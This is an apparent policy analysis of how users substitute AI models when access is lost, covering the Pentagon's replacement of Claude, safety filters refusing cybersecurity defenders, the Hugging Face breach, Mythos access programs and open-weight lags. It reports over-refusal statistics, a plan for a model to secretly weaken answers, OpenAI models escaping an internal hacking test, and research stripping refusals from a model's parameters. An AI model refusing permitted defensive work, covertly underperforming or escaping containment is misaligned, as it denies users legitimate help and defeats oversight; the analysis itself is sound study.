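Michael's 90 percent is the share of the work that had left Claude by September 10. The other 10 percent was still running on Claude, so none of it was being done without a model. The switching rate is different: it is the share of the departed work that moved to another model. Suppose a unit had used Claude for 100 tasks and 90 had left it by September. If 81 of those moved to a new model and the unit stopped using a language model for the other 9, the switching rate would also happen to be 0.9. If the unit stopped using one for 30 of the 90, the switching rate would be 0.67. In both cases, an official could truthfully report that 90 percent had transitioned.

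Michael did not say whether he was counting tasks, systems or users, and the department has not published a count of work it abandoned. But the rate was probably close to 1, because he described a move to other vendors and there are no public reports of units going back to manual analysis.

The Pentagon seems to have avoided a long gap between models. Hegseth required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude during the phase-out, Anthropic was willing to help, and the military kept using Claude in a war while engineers prepared the replacements. Based on Stanley's and Michael's accounts, the Maven work moved between mid-April and the summer, within roughly five months of the designation. Full removal took about seven months. A supplier that cut off access overnight would have caused a gap and made its customer's switching rate much lower for a time.

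All the reported replacements came from large American companies that already had Pentagon contracts. Conditions favored switching because the department could pay for the work, three rivals wanted the business, and a political order gave every office a deadline. Small security teams that lose access to a model have none of these advantages and could switch at a far lower rate.

The order also makes it hard to tell how the department would have responded to the two limits alone. Its staff had worked under them since 2024 while expanding their use of Claude. Without the designations, most would presumably have kept using Claude, and only work that ran into the limits would have needed another model. The near-complete switch is therefore better evidence of what happens when a large user has to leave a supplier than of what happens when a supplier forbids particular uses.

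### Whether the new models are better or worse

The switching rate is close to 1, meaning almost all users moved to another model rather than working without AI, so refusing Claude raised harm only if the replacements do more harm than Claude would have done. No measured before-and-after comparison is public, and the only available evidence is remarks, nearly all from people with a stake in the answer.

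Michael claimed that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT and found Grok "way faster" than both ChatGPT and Claude. In its court brief, Anthropic quotes department officials who had called Claude "far and away the best" model. Both judgments could be right, because the two groups were probably judging different generations of software. An installed Claude model does not change, so the department has to replace it to get a newer one, and after March it had strong reasons not to. Maven's users were therefore most likely comparing recent versions of ChatGPT with a Claude model from early 2026 or before, and would tend to prefer the newer model whoever had made it. The newer model is still an improvement for them, but their preference is not evidence that ChatGPT would beat the Claude model Anthropic could have supplied by September.

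An unnamed official was much less positive about the government's tools, telling Vincent that a task that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a personal Claude subscription. The official said GenAI.mil did not allow them to build agents (programs in which a model carries out a series of steps by itself), connect other software to the models, or use them inside an email inbox. These limits belong to the platform and would have applied to Claude too if the Pentagon had added it to GenAI.mil on the same terms. The comparison also doesn't show what the department lost by removing Claude, since GenAI.mil never had it. The estimate is only one person's, but it suggests that the tools around a model can matter more to a user than which company made it.

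None of these people mentioned mistakes. Users may like a model for its fluent summaries without noticing what they leave out. Comparing the harm would require giving both models the same past cases with known answers, letting analysts review the output as they normally would, and counting the errors they missed. It would also help to know whether units made more decisions after the switch.

According to evidence before the district court, the department and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before the department approves it. They use prompts that imitate real work and compare the results with baselines and human answers. If the department ran the same tests on the versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok that took over Claude's classified work, it has at least a rough idea of which model makes more mistakes. It has not published any such results.

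## Safety filters that block legitimate security work

If a safety filter blocks a security team's requests in the middle of an attack, the team may have only hours to find another model, whereas the Pentagon had months to replace Claude.

### Why filters confuse defenders with attackers

An analyst who finds a strange program on a server may ask a model how the program keeps running after a restart. Someone who wants to write such a program may ask the same question in the same words. A filter that works only from the text can't tell them apart, and adding an explanation doesn't reliably help because an attacker can make one up.

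*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example of three frontier models that refused a request, then complied when the same request had a different introduction. Filters based on apparent intent therefore block defenders who describe their work bluntly and miss attackers who disguise theirs. The paper proposes judging the request itself by how much the answer would contribute to an attack, how serious the risk is, how much it would help defenders, how often legitimate users need it and how technically complex it is. By that standard, a request to work out what an intruder did might pass even if it contains hundreds of attack commands, because the answer would be little use to someone planning a new attack. A professional tester who needs a working attack program would probably still have trouble getting one.

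Even an accurate filter blocks more legitimate requests than malicious ones, because attackers are rare. Suppose a model receives 1,000,000 requests, 1,000 (0.1 percent) of them malicious, and a filter blocks 95 percent of the malicious requests and 1 percent of the rest. It blocks 950 malicious requests and 9,990 legitimate ones, so about 91 percent of the requests it blocks are legitimate.

This filter may still be worth having. It blocks about 10.5 legitimate requests for each malicious one, so it does more good than harm if a malicious request would do more than 10.5 times the damage of a false refusal. That assumes blocked attackers give up. If most of them move to another model, a malicious request would have to do much more damage to justify the filter.

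The false refusals are also unlikely to be spread evenly among users. If security teams send 20,000 of the legitimate requests and receive half of the false refusals, the filter blocks a quarter of their requests. It blocks only about one in 200 from everyone else, who may hardly notice.

### The Hugging Face lockout

The break-in at Hugging Face lasted from July 9 to July 13, 2026 (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). To reconstruct it, the company's responders had to give a model large quantities of real attack commands and malicious code. Hugging Face wrote in its disclosure that it first tried hosted frontier models, which blocked these requests because their safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". It later identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work".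 Fable's automatic fallback to an older Opus model would probably not have helped, since Opus refused too.

The team then switched to GLM-5.2, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, and finished in hours without any data leaving its own machines. Hugging Face was unusually well placed to switch because it hosts open-weight models and had people who knew how to run one. It also helped that Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 only a month before. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, cites a Business Insider report that the model was on a par with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. A small hospital attacked in May, before that release, would have had a weaker substitute and perhaps no machine to run it on.

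The substitute worked, but the disclosure gives no error count for the reconstruction. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem of the incident, says in a post for the security training institute SANS that the team rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies because it could not tell stray test code from real malware. The rebuild was expensive, but it made a mistake in the analysis less likely to leave an infected machine running.

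Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that responders cannot have their tools refusing to examine malicious code, or their accounts flagged, during an attack. His business depends on open models, but the complaint fits what happened. Hugging Face said its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", but David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, used it to argue that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble. His argument is convincing for reading logs, which GLM-5.2 could do and which gives an attacker little. It is much weaker for tasks that an American model does better than any open-weight model, because removing the filter there would give attackers a capability they cannot get elsewhere.

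Hugging Face first thought the attacker was using either a commercial model tricked into ignoring its safeguards or an unrestricted open-weight model. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) announced that the attack had come from its own models, which had escaped from an internal test of their hacking ability. The incident is good evidence that filters can obstruct defenders, but because OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' refusals for the test, it does not show how easily criminals can get past the same filters.

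### How often models refuse defenders

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured refusals on 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Every prompt came from a defender with permission to do the work. The overall refusal rate was 12.2 percent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5 percent, GPT-4o 10.2 percent and the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B 6.6 percent.

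The refusal rate was highest for system hardening (closing off ways into a computer), at 43.8 percent, compared with 34.3 percent for malware analysis and 18.9 percent for incident response. No log analysis prompts were refused, although log analysis was what got Hugging Face blocked. The students sent single prompts to models from 2024, while Hugging Face sent large amounts of raw attack data to models from 2026. The name of a task evidently doesn't reliably predict whether a filter will allow it.

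The models refused students more often when they said they were authorized. They refused 21.8 percent of prompts with a phrase such as "I'm on the blue team" (the defending side), and 11.6 percent of prompts without one. When the researchers removed those phrases from refused prompts, the rate for the same tasks fell to 13.7 percent. Some of that drop may have come from trying again, since a model can answer a question it refused the first time. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models have learned to associate claims of permission with attackers, who often falsely claim it. They also report a 50 percent refusal rate for prompts that combined such a claim with words like "exploit", but their percentages imply that there were only about ten such prompts.

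Their count includes vague answers that omit useful detail as well as outright refusals. A hurried defender may not recognize a vague answer as a refusal, and so may not look for another model. Anthropic originally planned for Fable to secretly weaken its answers to requests about developing frontier language models. After an outcry, it agreed to make the switch to Opus 4.8 visible, Willison reports in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*.

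### Refusals of military questions

Estimates of how often models refuse military questions range from almost never to almost always. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) had US Army veterans write 221 realistic questions that they thought a model might consider unsafe, then put them to 31 public models. GPT-5.2 answered 4.2 percent, Claude 4.5 Opus answered 39.2 percent and Grok 4 answered 42.1 percent. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the highest refusal rate, 98.2 percent. DeepSeek R1 answered the most, 66.7 percent, but the Pentagon may not use it without a waiver.

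*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, the rules for using force and military ethics. Most of the models refused none of the questions. Qwen 3 Next 80B had the highest refusal rate, at 1.7 percent, followed by DeepSeek R1 at 1.3 percent, although DeepSeek R1 had been the model most willing to answer the veterans' questions.

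The choice of questions explains much of the gap. FitzGerald and colleagues selected questions to provoke refusals, while Johns and colleagues removed violent wording so that keywords would not trigger a filter. Answering a multiple-choice question about proportionality is also a less alarming task than explaining how an armed group operates. Military staff would probably meet a refusal rate between the two in their daily work. Those using a government version with looser terms, such as Claude Gov, might see fewer refusals than either study found with public models.

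Neither study followed users after a refusal. Some would rephrase the question and get an answer, so a refusal rate of 20 percent does not mean that 20 percent of the work moves to another model.

### Models retrained to refuse less

FitzGerald and colleagues work for EdgeRunner AI, which builds military models and so has a commercial reason to emphasize the problem. But the company's own model did poorly in their tests. EdgeRunner 20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that the company had trained further on military material, answered 3.0 percent of the veterans' questions, the same as the original model, so the extra training had not made it more willing to answer.

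The researchers then altered the model's parameters to suppress refusals, producing a series of versions. The table compares two of them with the original model and shows changes in scores relative to the original's.

| Version | Veterans' questions answered | Military test scores | General test scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.0% | – | – |
| Moderately altered | 69.5% | down 2.0% | down 2.3% |
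| Strongly altered | 93.1% | down 14.3% | down 5.6% |

Some losses were larger than the averages. The moderately altered version scored 13 percent lower on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. The strongly altered one scored 24 percent lower on questions about the C-130 transport aircraft but only 4 percent lower on cybersecurity questions. When the researchers read the new mistakes, they found that the reasoning was as long as usual but wrong more often, so a user would have no easy way to notice.

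The alterations also weakened refusals that most people would want to keep. The strongly altered version refused 10 percent of a separate set of harmful, non-military requests, compared with 95 percent for the least altered version. FitzGerald and colleagues conclude that suppressing refusals after training is a stopgap and that military models need their own training without the safety examples that teach them to refuse, but they did not test a model built that way.

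A military user whose request is refused can download another model and alter it to refuse less, and this substitute is relevant to a supplier weighing the harm of refusal. Staff might use the altered model for more decisions because of this, and each answer would be somewhat less reliable. Both changes would add errors.

### Verified access for defenders

Suppliers can also check users in advance and loosen the filter for approved accounts. Permission then depends on documents the supplier has examined rather than on a claim anyone could type.

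OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added levels for people willing to prove more about themselves, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. TestingCatalog reported that the program was expanding from a small pilot to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, with a version of GPT-5.4 tuned to refuse fewer security requests.

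By June, OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* offered most approved defenders GPT-5.5 with looser safeguards for jobs such as malware analysis. A separate model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was for work such as penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. Applicants may have to describe their organization, its security skills and their planned work. They can work only on systems they own or have permission to test. OpenAI does not say how long review takes, and buying its products does not guarantee approval.

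Anthropic had a similar program with one level of access, so Diana Kelley, a security chief quoted in SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*, was mistaken in saying that no frontier provider offered incident responders a verified path. In July, however, customers who used Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service could not join, and the program might have been too slow for others. Anthropic aimed to decide on applications within two business days. If Hugging Face had applied on Monday, July 13, the day the attack ended, a decision could have come as late as Wednesday and still met that target.

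Approval can be quicker. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes a researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved about three hours later. This is only one case, and the newsletter suggests the program may favor people with published security work, which many hospital IT staff lack.

After the incident OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its program and urged other defenders to apply. Anthropic reorganized its own in October, adding its Mythos models and dividing access into three tiers. The first version of the new rules set a target of seven business days for a decision, longer than in July. By December Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* had separate targets:

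| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Organizations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorized penetration testing and writing attack tools | Organizations | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organizations, reviewed with the US government | None |

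Individual applicants need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organizations give their registration details and attest to security measures such as multi-factor login. Red Team applicants must also show evidence of their work, such as testing certificates or redacted reports. The login rules matter because anyone who steals an approved account also gets its looser filter.

Anthropic warns that its filters may still block permitted work after approval. On many accounts an administrator must switch on the new access, and customers who reach Mythos through a cloud company wait about five more business days. Most members must also let Anthropic retain their data to look for misuse. Even with approval, a responder in Hugging Face's position would have had to send the attacker's data to another company. Hugging Face avoided this by using GLM-5.2.

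A security firm also needs separate approval to use its access for clients, and approval takes about a week. A hospital that calls in a firm during an attack therefore relies on the firm having already applied.

Military and intelligence users may find it harder to get access. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says the company is more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because they might pass the capabilities on or put them to other uses. OpenAI's application terms provide for a separate government program, limited to authorized defensive work.

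Neither supplier advertises a faster route for an attack in progress. Lee warns in the SANS post that "an exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends trying the commercial model on real malicious files too, before an emergency. Teams with a tested local model will switch to it more readily the next time a filter blocks them, but they will at least know something about it.

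## Limited releases and the defenders left out

A limited release is meant to give a chosen group of defenders time to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers get tools that could find the same flaws.

Organizations outside the group can benefit too. If Microsoft uses the model to find a flaw in Windows and ships a patch, a hospital that installs the patch is safer even if it has never used the model. But the patch doesn't fix flaws in a billing program the hospital's own staff wrote, or a remote login they left open to the internet. For those, the hospital has to rely on whatever model it can get.

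### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Instead it set up Project Glasswing, which gave access to 11 named partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use.

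The model soon found flaws that people and older tools had missed for years. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. In its May update, Anthropic reported that Mozilla had fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of the Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it found in version 148 with the public model Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time, which could explain part of the increase.

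Fixing the flaws was slower than finding them. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, and reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 findings that the model had rated as serious. About 91 percent were real flaws, and 62 percent were as serious as the model had estimated. By May 22 Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75. Many of the reports were recent and some patches probably went uncounted, but several maintainers said they were overloaded, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. The maintainers needed help writing patches more than they needed more discoveries. Access to the model might have provided some of that help, since many partners were using it to write patches by June.

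Patches can also help attackers by revealing the flaws they fix. Firefox's source code is public, so a fix can appear there before users receive the update. *Open-weight models*, a page of findings from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. When a limited release produces a surge of fixes, organizations that update slowly may face more danger until they install them.

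### Which governments had access

The National Security Agency was one of the early users of Anthropic's Mythos, even though the Pentagon, which oversees the agency, had banned the company's products. Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* cites two sources for this, one of whom said others in the department were using the model too. The sources did not know what the NSA was using it for, but other organizations mostly used it to search their own systems for flaws. *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that by June, testing with Mythos had found vulnerabilities in secret US government systems. It was unclear whether attackers could have exploited them immediately.

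The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect banks, power plants and other essential services, did not have access to Mythos in April. Anthropic had briefed the agency on the model, according to Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos*. CISA had lost more than a third of its staff, but Axios could not establish whether turmoil there explained the delay. The White House was negotiating access for civilian agencies. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* says the model could help the Energy and Treasury departments work out where companies and local governments were open to attack.

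On June 11, *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* (Kelley, 2026) reported that officials were still considering whether to give the agency access. Six days later, *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that CISA had received access about a week earlier but still had no clear guidance from the White House. The agency had waited about nine weeks. By early July, one of its teams was using Mythos to scan government code and had found a "large number" of flaws, according to anonymous sources in a Reuters report summarized in CPO Magazine's *Inside Sources Claim CISA is Using Mythos to Find Security Vulnerabilities*. Anthropic chose who got the model first, but the government probably also affected how long CISA waited.

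The NSA's British counterparts said they had access through the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members in over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare organizations. Allied users' access also depends on the US government, whose June 2026 export order cut them off from the newer Mythos 5.

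After the expansion, the program had about 200 members. Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, so fewer than one in a thousand of them had Mythos. The program's protection was greater than that fraction suggests, because fixing one member's software could also protect many outsiders. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the new members, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

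Adding members also creates more ways for the model to leak. In April, three people used a vendor's systems to get into Mythos without permission, and Anthropic cut off their access. Cal-CSIC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's cybersecurity center to public bodies in the state, warned that vendor portals and preview systems were part of the risk of sharing such a model.

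### What the others used

The California bulletin gives some idea of what small public utilities could do without Mythos. It mostly recommended ordinary security work, such as turning on multi-factor login, changing default passwords and patching critical flaws sooner. It also suggested commercial tools that use AI to find insecure code, including GitHub Advanced Security. But public bodies often patch slowly because taking their systems offline disrupts services, and the bulletin left help for under-resourced organizations until the "longer term". It is unknown how many small utilities used any AI model for this work.

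Larger companies could use Claude Security, which ran on the public model Claude Opus 4.7. Its customers patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks, compared with the 75 serious flaws that open-source maintainers had patched after Anthropic's reports. The companies could fix their own code immediately, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. The comparison suggests that a weaker model can do a lot of good when enough people act on its findings. It doesn't show that Opus was nearly as useful as Mythos, because Anthropic did not say how serious the 2,100 flaws were.

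Open-source maintainers could apply for Mythos through a separate program, and those without access could still receive reports from Anthropic's scans. Some defenders could also run an open-weight model, as Hugging Face did in July, though few are as well equipped as that company.

Anthropic released a related public model, Fable 5, in early June, only about two months after announcing Mythos Preview, but its filter blocked some of the security work that outsiders would have wanted Mythos for. In October, Anthropic opened its most capable models to a wider range of approved security teams and moved Glasswing's members into the highest access tier.

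### The November pause

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused general release of new frontier models "until we can improve our misuse classifiers" (its safety filters). Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that the filters had not reached the standard that more capable models require. The pause has delayed some launches and has no fixed end date because it depends on progress with the filters.

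Defenders who use Anthropic's existing public models keep access to them. But under the October access program, Anthropic promised approved security teams new models as they appeared. If it keeps that promise during the pause, approved teams will move further ahead of everyone else with each new model. Better filters could eventually help defenders outside the program too, by blocking fewer legitimate requests.

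### Whom a restriction delays

Restricting a model is meant to delay attackers, but it may delay defenders without access for longer. Commey models sophisticated attackers as obtaining an adequate substitute at a yearly rate λ_S, and these defenders as obtaining one at a yearly rate λ_D. The substitute could be a rival's product, an open-weight model or, for attackers, a stolen copy. Each group's monthly chance of getting one stays the same until it succeeds, so its average wait is 1/λ years.

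The model gives less weight to access that comes later, using a discount rate ρ. Someone who gets a substitute after T years and then keeps it has e^(−ρT)/ρ discounted years of access. Averaging over all possible waits gives

λ / (ρ(λ + ρ))

This number rises with λ, so attackers get more discounted access than defenders exactly when λ_S is greater than λ_D. The restriction then favors attackers relative to defenders.

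Commey's baseline sets ρ at 0.35, λ_S at 0.95 and λ_D at 0.70. Attackers then wait about 1.05 years on average and defenders about 1.43. The results are

- attackers: 0.95 / (0.35 × 1.30) = 2.088 discounted years
- defenders: 0.70 / (0.35 × 1.05) = 1.905 discounted years

The attackers' advantage is about 0.18 discounted years. But if the company released the model to everyone immediately, each group would have 1/0.35, or 2.857, discounted years. The restriction delays both groups, so attackers lose 0.77 discounted years and defenders lose 0.95.

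Whether the restriction reduces harm then depends on what each group would have done with the lost time. Counting only these two groups, it reduces harm if attackers would do more than about 1.2 times as much damage with a year of access as defenders would prevent with a year of access (0.95 divided by 0.77).

Opportunistic attackers would misuse a tool if it were easy to get but would not look for a substitute, so a restriction stops most of them while it lasts. Commey treats their misuse as a separate harm of wide release. If that harm is large enough, a restriction can be worthwhile even when sophisticated attackers find substitutes faster than defenders do.

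### Whether chosen defenders finish in time

A limited release gives outsiders a real head start only if the chosen defenders put their fixes in place before attackers find a substitute and before the wider release. If defenders deploy protection at rate μ and the exclusive period lasts τ years, the chance of this is

μ/(μ + λ_S) · (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ))

The fraction is the chance that defenders finish before attackers if both have unlimited time. The expression in parentheses is the chance that at least one side finishes before the exclusive period ends.

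If defenders need two years on average (μ = 0.5), attackers need three months (λ_S = 4) and the exclusive period lasts one year, the chance of success is 0.5/4.5 × (1 − e^(−4.5)), or about 11 percent. Extending the period hardly helps, because the chance is only one in nine even with no time limit. With Commey's baseline rates, where defenders need less than five months on average (μ = 2.5), a one-year period succeeds about 70 percent of the time.

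Project Glasswing's patching figure is more encouraging but probably too optimistic. Anthropic said that a serious flaw found by Mythos took two weeks to patch on average, which would make μ about 26. That average probably covers only flaws already patched, and about 455 of the 530 serious flaws that maintainers knew of were still open. A patch also protects nobody until users install it. And the formula assumes that the chosen group does not leak the model, but three outsiders gained access to Mythos within weeks of its announcement.

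### Comparing four release policies

Commey also compares four policies on a single welfare scale that combines benefits, attacks, misuse and the downside of an irreversible release. Scores can be negative, and higher is better.

| Policy | Baseline score | Share of 2,048 tests in which it was best |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled access only | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Selected defenders first, then open weights with safeguards | −1.067 | 31.3% |
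| Open weights with safeguards immediately | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Open weights with few restrictions immediately | −1.955 | 6.8% |

In the baseline case of Commey's model, a limited release followed by a public one does slightly better than immediate release with safeguards. The best exclusive period is 1.72 years, but Commey does not recommend that length because the model allows no more than two years.

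Commey varied 13 inputs across the 2,048 tests, and each policy came out best in some tests. Controlled access came out best in only 2.5 percent of the tests with the least opportunistic misuse, but in 38.2 percent of those with the most. The figure was 12.9 percent in the tests where attackers could find substitutes fastest and 25.3 percent in those where they were slowest.

The inputs are illustrative assumptions, and the share of tests a policy wins is not the probability that the policy is right. The shares depend heavily on the range of input values the analyst allows. Controlled access won 7.7 percent of the tests when Commey narrowed the ranges and 32.3 percent when Commey widened them.

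Anthropic's approach also does not quite match any of the four policies. Anthropic followed the limited release of Mythos Preview with a filtered model that people could use but not download. Commey's winning policy ends with a public download, so its score is little evidence of whether Anthropic made the best choice.

### The lag of open-weight models in cybersecurity

Nobody has measured λ_S or λ_D, but two research groups have measured how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones on cybersecurity tests. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its cybersecurity index, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

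AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that open-weight models trailed the frontier by four to seven months in July, down from six to ten for most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four months before it. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got about as far as a model released almost seven months before it. AISI considers the simulated attacks weaker evidence because it had only a few of them, and they included no defenders.

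Developers' own results can make the gap look smaller. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 beat both Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws but trailed both at developing attacks that use them, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai itself released GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners at first.

If the gap that Epoch AI measured applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight model would match it by October or November 2026. But AISI warned that its own estimate could not predict how soon open-weight models would repeat Mythos's unusually large jump. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of that class within six to twelve months.

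*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) goes too far in arguing that these advances have largely settled whether to restrict Mythos. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable in cybersecurity than the strongest closed American models. Six months is also long enough to fix many flaws if maintainers have the staff.

A wait of six and a half months would correspond to a rate of about 1.85, almost twice Commey's baseline for attackers. With that rate as λ_S, the chance that chosen defenders finish within a one-year exclusive period falls from 70 to about 57 percent. But once developers publish a model's parameters, attackers and defenders can download them on the same day. If both groups could use the model immediately and had no other substitute, λ_S and λ_D would be equal and attackers would have no access advantage.

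In practice, defenders may take longer than attackers to put the model to use. Commey notes that the developer of Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, recommends at least 64 specialized AI chips to run it. An intelligence agency can buy those, while a small water utility would probably have to rent them or pay a hosting company. The utility might also need approval before using a Chinese model, which a criminal group does not need.

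In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe (2026) argues that restrictions mostly hurt defenders. He writes that skilled attackers can already break into almost any organization and will avoid closed models whose suppliers monitor use. He adds that defenders are more numerous, have more computing power and can check their software before releasing it. Saxe would make the strongest closed models widely available while their suppliers watch for abuse, and release open-weight models more freely.

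His argument is strongest for attackers who already have good tools and so lose little when a model is withheld. It is weaker for the opportunistic attackers in Commey's model, who might become dangerous only if a much better tool were easy to get. Monitoring could catch some of them on a closed model, but not after an open-weight release.

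## How much accuracy a weaker model costs

A substitute model that lags by six months may catch up in about that time, but how many more mistakes it makes until then depends heavily on the task. On some tests, a model that anyone can download does as well as the best American models, and on others it scores half as much or less.

### Rivals, open-weight models and older models

A user who loses one frontier model and can buy another may lose very little general capability. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's index of overall capability, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The testing company Artificial Analysis scored them 58 and 53 on its own index, as Willison (2026) notes in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, so the two testers disagreed about whether a user switching between them would lose any capability. Rankings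 also change quickly. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record of 174 on Epoch's index in November, while its predecessor had scored 166.

Open-weight models are further behind. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took each model's score on an Artificial Analysis index and looked up when a public closed model had first reached it. On December 3, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The Pentagon may not use Chinese systems without a waiver, so for its staff the lag is about six months. The lag also grows between releases. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its parameters on November 4, and another 29 days had passed by December 3.

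These figures may make open-weight models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, sometimes without meaning to. A military or security user's problems are more like the private questions.

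A model can also be much worse than a slightly newer one from the same supplier. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 at the start of September and Fable 5.2 ten weeks later. On a set of simple questions, most of them about images, Fable 5.1 got 14.3 percent wrong and Fable 5.2 got 6.6 percent wrong. Users of a classified network whose installed model is six months old could therefore lose more accuracy than they would by changing supplier.

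### How the gap changes with the task

The US government's AI testing center ran GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that Hugging Face fell back on, through the same tests as several closed American models. The results in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) include these scores, in percent:

| Test | Task | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
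| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Advanced high school mathematics | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing reported software faults | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| CTF-Archive | Hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| ExploitBench | Building attacks on known browser flaws | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

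GLM-5.2 trailed Mythos Preview by 1.5 points on the science questions, which is within the margin of error, but by 38 points on PortBench. PortBench is also a private test, and Z.ai seems to overstate its model's ability there. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but the model scored significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on a software test of CAISI's own.

When Fable's filter blocked a cybersecurity question, Opus 4.8 answered instead. A user who only wanted a fact explained would have lost almost no accuracy, but on ExploitBench Opus 4.8 scored a third lower than Mythos Preview. CAISI ran the closed models with their outer safety filters switched off, so an ordinary customer could not have got all of that performance from either model.

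ExploitBench gives a model 41 flaws in the engine that runs web programs in the Chrome browser, along with the patch for each, and scores how powerful an attack the model can build. Attackers do this work, but defenders also do it to learn which flaws in a long list are dangerous enough to fix first. It is very different from reading the logs of a past attack, which GLM-5.2 did successfully for Hugging Face.

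General ability was also a poor guide to this kind of work for another Chinese model, Kimi K3. By Raschka's measure, it was 95 days behind the closed frontier at launch. But when British and American government testers measured its hacking ability in July, it scored 32.2 percent overall, while the top US models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

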